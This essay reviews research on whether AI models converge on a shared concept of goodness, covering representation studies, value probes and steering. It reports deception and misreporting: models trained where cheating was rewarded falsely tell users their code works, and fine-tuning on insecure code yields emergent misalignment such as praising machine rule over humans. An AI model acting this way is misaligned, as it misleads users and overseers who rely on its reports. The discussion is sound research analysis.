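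Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The language models in the study, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, are several years old.

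Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the EPFL group calibrated the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, that calibration changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle of the models or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

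They also examined another group's finding that neighbour agreement collapses on much larger sets of items. This happens partly because a larger set contains closer neighbours. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a spaniel may be other dogs, whereas among a million they may all be spaniels in similar poses. Two models can both place dogs near other dogs but disagree about which spaniels are most alike. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, agreement stayed nearly stable.

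In the same paper, Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, two learners with different training objectives come to agree on the order of distances between items but not on the distances themselves. This result fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, and it implies that what learners share depends partly on how similar their training is. It is suggestive at most, because trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of the paper's predictions.

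None of these studies concerns goodness, because the items were captioned pictures. Agreement about which items are neighbours also would not establish a shared value concept. Two models could both place teasing next to mockery, while one counts both as cruel and the other counts neither. The studies are also poor evidence that even the concept of a dog forms independently, since people chose what to photograph, took the photographs and wrote the captions. *An Ontology of Representations* makes this objection more generally, arguing that models converge on a statistical picture of the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories.

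### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a better source of evidence about values. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they asked the model selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of machines ruling over humans. The original model almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

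The control shows that the change depended on whether the code would harm someone who had not asked for it, and not on the code alone. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes later experiments by Turner and colleagues, who produced the same kind of spread by training models on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then found that models trained separately on narrow tasks had developed similar internal directions associated with misalignment, and they used a direction from one model to suppress bad behaviour in another.

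In *Dialogue*, davidad counts these results as evidence for his view. He argues that if training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, training on good behaviour should generalise too, and that in either case the model can apply a moral concept to new situations. Alfour says he cares very little about these results, but has not studied them closely.

The results bear on McDowell's suggestion that cruel acts may have nothing in common apart from their cruelty. Insecure code and reckless advice about skydiving also have very little in common, yet a small change to a model makes both more likely, so something inside the model must connect them. That could be a representation of badness, or of a type of person, since novels and internet forums contain plenty of characters who would sabotage someone's code and also sneer at humanity. A model that had learned to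 imitate such characters could generalise in this way without any concept of goodness that applied beyond them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that narrowly trained models become misaligned on some questions much more than on others. They could predict how well a model would do on individual questions after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand, even when they used the version that had only learned to predict text. The connections between different kinds of bad behaviour were therefore probably there already, and the narrow training made use of them.

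This makes emergent misalignment fairly good evidence that models learn a broad moral category by observing humans. It can't show whether a mind would form that category independently, because the models' predictive structure came from human writing. The shared directions are weaker evidence than they may appear. Models that start as copies of one parent already have the same structure before anyone trains them on bad advice, so they would be expected to change in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also warns that two behaviours can use the same components for different jobs, since researchers have found substantial overlap between the circuits for quite different tasks.

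### Looking for particular values inside models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked inside six open models of modest size (three to nine billion parameters) for ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

For each value they had GPT-4o write 400 sentences about it and 400 about something else, and used short explanations of these sentences as training text. GPT-4o then gave every word in the explanations a score from 0 to 6 for how relevant it was to the value. With these scores the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a value off the model's internal activity x:

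P(x) = max(w · x + b, 0)

The list of numbers w picks out a direction in the model's activity, and b shifts the zero point. The researchers trained the probes only on abstract explanations, so they could test whether the same directions respond to stories that never mention the value. In one story, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering its faded entries. A probe for curiosity should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" does not appear.

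In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the other nine. They did the same for passages in which a model reasoned about a decision. The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of w to its activity while it was reading. Strengthening "equality" made the model more likely to judge that an event had to do with equality and to choose the option that favoured it. Weakening it had the opposite effect.

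Steering did not change the models' judgements of the abstract explanations. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that the models were already nearly certain whether each explanation concerned the value. The researchers had removed the clearest cases from the stories and decisions, which left more room for steering to have an effect.

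The study shows that what a model learns from general statements about a value is connected to how it interprets particular events and what it chooses, which is more than a list of definitions would provide. But the unrelated sentences were often about different subjects, such as a breeze carrying the scent of wildflowers through a park, so a probe could separate them from sentences about patriotism by topic. As with emotions, words that tend to occur together may account for much of the result. A harder test would be whether the probe for courage distinguishes a firefighter from a man who risks his life for a small bet, since both stories would involve danger.

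Goodness is not among the ten values, and two of them, satiety and rest, are hardly moral. GPT-4o produced the labels, and the researchers checked the probes against ratings from three newer language models. All four models had learned from human text, so the study is evidence only about learning from observation.

### What shared training data leaves open

Every model in these studies learned from human records, which limits what their agreement with humans can prove. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that goodness is a natural abstraction and that models merely absorb it from the texts they share. She sees a 95% chance that models will agree with humans about most moral cases if goodness is a natural abstraction, and a 90% chance if they absorbed it. Finding that they do agree should raise her probability that it is a natural abstraction only from 50% to about 51%. Testing more models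 adds very little, because models trained on overlapping texts don't provide independent evidence.

davidad's own account makes human writing essential. In a second conversation, Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, discussed how a model comes to understand goodness. davidad said it was crucial that today's models had processed all human literature before they began to pursue goals. He suggested that specifying a good starting point may take gigabits of information, which the training texts happen to contain. Designers who tried to reach it by rewarding an untrained system would find this almost impossible. AlphaZero shows what can happen when a system has no such texts.

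He nevertheless expects independent minds to discover some values, including non-coercion, compassion and the relief of suffering. He does not expect all of them to build Buddhist shrines or to adopt "one human, one vote", partly because, in the case of voting, it can be hard to say what counts as one individual. His reasons come from a theory about how minds in different universes might coordinate, and language models provide no evidence for that theory. AlphaZero is not good evidence against him either. Go has two players with exactly opposed aims and nobody to help, so even a mind disposed to form a concept of goodness would have had no use for it in the game.

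Evidence that models had corrected human concepts would be more informative than evidence that they had learned them. Models would have to agree on a view that most of their training texts contradict, and careful people would have to come to accept that view for their own reasons. A researcher could train a model only on texts from before some moral change, such as the abolition of slavery, and test whether it reached the later view. Some of those texts would already oppose slavery, so the researcher would have to remove them too. Even then, the result would show only what can be extracted from human records.

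Some anecdotal evidence points against convergence. A commenter on *Dialogue* reported that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes answered political questions with the view most common among speakers of the language used to ask them, and were more moralistic about drug use in Russian. If the report is accurate, those versions had learned several local conceptions of what is good without merging them into one.

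Testing whether a concept of goodness forms independently would require learners that had never seen human language, pictures or games. They would have to live together in a simulated world long enough to face some of the problems that Darwin's bees and humans share, such as dividing food, raising young and dealing with those who take without giving. The designers could not reward cooperation or fairness, since this would build in the result they were testing for. Researchers would then look for an internal variable that guided how the learners treated each other, and compare what it covered with what people call good in the same situations.

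The researchers would have to change one condition at a time to tell whether goodness is a natural abstraction or only a convergent one. They could let some populations live in families and others in hives, or vary individuals' senses and amount of memory. If the variable covered nearly the same acts in all of these worlds, goodness would begin to look natural. If it changed with the social structure, goodness would be convergent at best. The researchers would also have to search for cases where the learners' verdicts differed from ours, as people do when they alter a picture of an apple until a classifier labels it a toaster, and not just check a sample of ordinary cases.

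Finding the variable would itself be difficult. A probe trained on human judgements can pick out whatever combination of the learners' internal quantities best matches those judgements, even if the learners don't use that combination. The researchers would need to identify the variable by its role in the learners' decisions before comparing it with the human concept. Wentworth's proposed test of convergence avoids part of this difficulty by using worlds whose abstractions the experimenters already know, but nobody knows in advance what the abstraction of good would be.

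A smaller experiment is possible now. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested training one learner on another's outputs and checking whether the two generalise similarly to new cases. Researchers could do this with moral judgements and learners of very different designs to measure how easily one kind of mind learns the concept of goodness from another.

### Representing goodness and acting on it

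A commenter on *Dialogue* suggested that a model might know what good means but not care. Alfour complained that Claude deceived him in ordinary conversation and when writing code, and he took this as a reason to doubt that it had grasped goodness. davidad, who has reason to play such behaviour down, agreed that language models "even as of 2026, often try to deceive their users", and that this is bad. He blamed it partly on their later training, in which coding tasks had rewarded cheating, and partly on instructions from companies that address the model in a hostile tone.

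If he is right about the cause, the deception is weak evidence about which concepts the models have. A model that falsely reports that its code works may not represent this as wrong, or it may represent it as dishonest and do it anyway because training rewarded the report. Researchers could begin to distinguish these possibilities by showing the same model an unattributed record of the episode and asking what was wrong with it. A model that condemns the report fluently might only be repeating what people say about lying, so the questions would have to include unfamiliar cases where a small change in the facts makes an honest report misleading.

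Steering experiments give some reason to think that a model's representation of a value affects its choices, at least when other considerations are evenly balanced. Emergent misalignment shows how easily further training can reverse that effect. A model that had learned from human writing to tell good conduct from bad could use that knowledge to behave well or badly. A model that deceives its user and can then say exactly why that was wrong therefore still counts as evidence that another kind of mind can learn the concept.
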